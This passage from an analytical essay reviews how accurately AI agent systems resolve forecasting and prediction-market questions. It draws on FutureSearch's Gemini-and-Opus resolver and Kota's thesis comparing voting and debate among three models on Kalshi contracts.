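Three AI agents, each able to search the web and read pages in several steps, worked on every question. All three ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, two with the same prompt and one with a different one. The system used their answer if they agreed, and otherwise a fourth agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, decided. The system resolved 436 questions to Yes and 1,058 to No, and annulled five.

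The three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, just under 9%. The two with the same prompt disagreed on 70 (4.7%), and each of them disagreed with the third, which had a different prompt, on about 100 (about 6.7%). So most of the disagreement would have arisen even if all three had used the same prompt. This matters for Gooen's opinion fuzzing because it suggests that, on factual questions, repeating a prompt reveals much of the variation that rewording it would. But Bosse and colleagues compared only two prompts, and a worse prompt might have made more difference.

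To measure accuracy, they hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 of the questions, chosen at random. The expert disagreed with the system on four. The system had recorded one Yes that should have been a No and one No that should have been a Yes, and it had answered two questions that it should have annulled.

Four errors in 100 is 4%, but Bosse and colleagues report an error rate of 4.9%. They used a Bayesian estimate, which combines the sample with an assumption about what was likely beforehand. They assumed that every error rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the check. The effect on the average is the same as adding one imaginary wrong answer and one imaginary right answer to the sample:

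(4 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 5/102 ≈ 4.9%

This keeps a small sample from producing an absurd estimate. If the expert had found no errors, the estimate would have been 1/102, or about 1%, instead of zero. The assumption probably makes the estimate slightly too high here, since few people would have thought a 90% error rate as likely as a 5% one.

The uncertainty around the estimate matters more than the choice between 4% and 4.9%. The 95% interval is 1.6% to 9.8%, or about 24 to 147 wrong outcomes across all 1,499 questions. Even a rate in the middle of that range would noticeably distort forecasters' scores.

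Each manual check took 13 minutes on average, so the whole sample took almost 22 hours; the slowest check took 55 minutes. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many checks, or about 87 hours. Checking every question would take about 325 hours.

Only one expert did the checking, so it is unknown how often a second expert would have disagreed. With so few errors, one or two mistaken checks would change the result considerably. The expert also used AI tools, but carefully verified their output. If a tool led the expert to the same misleading article that the resolver had relied on, both would reach the same wrong answer and the error would go uncounted. Having two experts check some of the questions, one of them without AI, would show how serious these problems are.

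### Questions it should have left unanswered

The system was bad at recognising questions that nobody could resolve fairly. The expert concluded that three of the 100 needed annulling, and the system had caught only one. For one of the three, the US government shutdown had stopped data collection. For the other two, the permitted sources did not publish the necessary figures.

One in three may be an overestimate. If 3% of all 1,499 questions needed annulling, there were about 45 of them. The system annulled five, so it would have caught at most one in nine.

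The system's design helps explain this. The Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions, since they tended to accept the snippets on a search page without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. All five annulments came from Opus 4.5, which saw a question only when the Gemini agents disagreed. If all three Gemini agents guessed the same answer to a question that was impossible to resolve, Opus never saw it. Checking every question separately for annulment might fix much of this.

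The accuracy figure also covers only questions that AI agents had already screened. The system drafted 14,073 questions and kept about one in nine. It kept a question only if it got the top rating for both quality and clarity and another agent was very certain that an AI could resolve it. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions it kept and still rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. A platform that let its users write the questions would probably see more errors than FutureSearch did.

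Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions needed annulling, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. That is a good result for automatically written questions, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to Metaculus because some of its questions stay open for years, which leaves more time for a source to disappear or an unforeseen case to come up.

### When nothing seems to have happened

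About 71% of the questions resolved to No, and for many of those the system had to establish that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five people or organisations connected with Venezuela to its list, under either of two executive orders, between mid-October and the end of December 2025. The Gemini agents got it wrong. The reliable way to check is to go through the sanctions database.

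Agents at the time had trouble with databases of this kind. They often failed when they had to fill in a form, use a site's search bar or click to load more of a page, and they struggled to find particular figures in long PDFs. They could usually work around these problems because most facts appear in several places. The sample of 100 is too small to show how often the system missed events that happened, because it probably contained only about 30 questions whose true answer was Yes. The expert found that the system had marked one of these No.

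A better model can make up for some of these weaknesses. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any road-safety grants for the 2025 financial year on its awards pages within a certain period. Gemini 3 Pro looked at the current page, found that it was last updated within the period, and answered without checking further. Opus 4.5, depending on its prompt, either recognised that it could not verify the answer or found copies of the page from the right dates in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

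Gooen had left open how much progress will come from better models and how much from the software around them. A forum summary of *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting & Epistemics* lists this among the main uncertainties. The grants example points to better models, although Opus also needed software to browse the archive.

### Three models and one search

Kota (2026) tested whether different models resolve questions better together than alone in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. The thesis covers 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market whose staff resolve its contracts. An answer counted as correct if it matched Kalshi's.

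The models were DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and one from OpenAI. Kota names the OpenAI model as GPT-5 nano when describing the method, but the results tables list GPT-4o, so it is unclear which one produced the figures. For each question, a single search collected up to ten sources, and all three models read the same ones. Any difference between their answers therefore came from how they interpreted the evidence.

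Kota compared the models working alone with two ways of combining them, voting and debate. In voting, the models answered independently, and either the majority won or more confident models' votes counted for more. In debate, each model answered, read the other two models' answers and reasoning, and could revise its answer before a final vote.

| Resolver | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.2% |
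| OpenAI model alone | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after debate | 76.1% |

Answering No to everything would have scored 59%. The best vote beat DeepSeek alone by one percentage point, or 12 questions, which is a small return for running three models. If each model were right 82% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority of them would be right far more often:

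0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.91

The gain was so small because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was wrong too 77% of the time. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, close to the 0.5 used earlier to illustrate why averaging can't remove shared mistakes. Kota's figures imply that the majority vote got 203 questions wrong, and that the models were unanimous on 114 of those, so no method of counting votes could have produced the right answer on them.

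One of the shared mistakes involved a contract on whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources put the House bill's cuts at about $625 billion and indicated that the Senate version would cut over $200 billion more. Kalshi had resolved the contract to Yes. All three models interpreted these figures correctly, but they answered No because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

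Other errors came from the search. One contract was on whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above a certain level between March 2025 and January 2026, but the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models saw no report that the index had passed that level and took this as evidence that it hadn't, when in fact it had. An agent that could search again would have had a good chance of finding the index's actual values.

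This is one reason Kota's accuracy of about 83% and FutureSearch's 95% are not directly comparable. FutureSearch's agents could keep searching, used stronger models and worked on questions selected for being easy to resolve. Kota's questions came from a real market, and the models did badly on many of them. The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions and 79% of political questions, but only 58% of company questions. Developers have released stronger models since both studies, so current systems may well do better than either figure.

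### Did debate make the models worse?

The debate system got 81 fewer questions right than the majority vote. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models persuading the others to abandon correct answers. But the models changed only 88 individual answers during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The net loss of two correct answers is too small to support persuasion as the main explanation.

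Most of the gap existed before any model had read another's argument. When all three models agreed in the opening round of the debate, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% for unanimous answers in the independent vote. The two procedures should have been the same up to that point, so something, perhaps the prompts, must have differed. So the experiment is only weak evidence that debate does harm. It gives no sign that debate helps much either, since the system was right on only about 54% of the questions where the models had initially disagreed.

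### Deciding when to ask a person

Disagreement between the models is still a useful warning. In the independent vote, a two-to-one majority was right only 58% of the time. When all three models agreed and their average stated confidence was roughly 0.91 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, they were right on 97.9% of 563 questions. Unanimous answers with lower confidence were right 75% of the time.

Kota proposes accepting the confident, unanimous answers and referring everything else to people. This rule would have settled 47% of these questions automatically, with about 12 errors, and left 626 for human resolvers. At FutureSearch's average of 13 minutes each, those would take about 136 hours, compared with 258 hours for the full set. Accepting every unanimous answer would settle 82% automatically, but more than one in nine of those answers would be wrong.

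Kota worked out the rule on the same questions used to measure its accuracy, so it might do somewhat worse on new ones. The rule also gives little protection against planted stories, since nobody would review an answer on which all the models confidently agreed. A platform could reduce this risk by having people review a random sample of the confident answers and every contract with a lot of money at stake.

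UMA, whose token holders vote on disputed Polymarket contracts, has built an AI resolver called OOTruthBot with a different safeguard. According to Kota, it compares its answers with current Polymarket prices and can reply that it is too early to tell. It costs about half a cent per question. Kota gives its accuracy as about 90% in one place and 78% in another, so neither figure is much use. The price comparison should catch careless errors, but a trader who planted a false story might also have moved the price.

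Kota also describes a test by Chainlink Labs, part of a business that supplies outside data to blockchains. Its resolver, which used GPT-4o, was right on 89% of 1,660 Polymarket outcomes and on 99.7% of those about sports. Every market in the test had over $100,000 in trading, so news coverage was probably plentiful. Chainlink also did not exclude events that the model could have learned about in training, which may have raised the score.

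### Judgment questions

All of these tests used questions whose answers somebody could look up, at least in principle. We can infer little from them about how AI systems would handle judgment questions, such as how good a strategy was. When Gooen argued for AI strategists in February 2025, he wanted to get the basic shape of the discussion right first and add more hard data later.

Researchers could test his scheme for rating strategies after ten years by giving models ten-year-old research proposals and a record of what came of them. They could then compare the models' ratings with those of several experts who had seen the same record. If the experts often disagreed, no model could match them all, and a human panel would also be a somewhat unpredictable judge.

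A simpler but less relevant test would be to ask models to pick the better of two new proposals. Research plans should be easier to judge after someone has tried them, so a model that did poorly on new proposals might still give useful ratings with hindsight.
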